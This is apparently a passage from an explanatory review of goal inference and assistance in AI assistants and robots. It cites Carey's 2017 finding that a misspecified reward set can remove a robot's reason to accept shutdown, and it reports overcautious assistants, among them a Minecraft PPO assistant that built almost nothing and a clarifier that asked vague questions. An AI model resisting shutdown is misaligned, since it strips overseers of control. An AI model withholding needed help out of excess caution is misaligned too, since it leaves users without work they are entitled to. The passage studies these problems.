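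*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows with several examples that a mistake in a robot's set of possible rewards can remove its reason to switch off when told to. Carey argues for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small, verified component instead of the whole model of human preferences.

Language models can propose goals that no designer listed, as in Fu and colleagues' robot arm, but they may take a long time to settle on the right one. In simulations from *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), small language models first guessed the goal correctly 41% of the way through the interaction on average, and made their last wrong guess at 60%. They made about 13 mistakes per interaction.

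### Too much caution

An assistant can avoid wrong guesses by waiting, but *MindZero* points out that waiting also has a drawback. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task takes a user 20 steps alone, correct help halves the remaining steps, and wrong help adds 6. Correct help saves 10 steps if it comes at the start, but only 5 if it comes after the user has taken 10 steps.

| When the assistant starts helping | Chance it has the right goal | Average total steps |
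|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50% | 18 |
| After 4 steps | 90% | 13.4 |
| After 10 steps | 100% | 15 |
| Never | – | 20 |

Waiting for certainty takes 1.6 steps longer here than accepting a 10% chance of error. Training can also make an assistant too cautious, as with the PPO assistant in Minecraft that built almost nothing and the clarifier that kept asking vague questions.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake a very unsteady user with a familiar goal for someone pursuing a new one. It would then withdraw its help from a person who may need it more than most. Direct teleoperation wouldn't help that person either, since it would carry out every unsteady movement.

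In other situations, an assistant is right to hesitate before obeying. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child accidentally switches on manual driving. An assistant that follows commands literally would hand over control in both cases.
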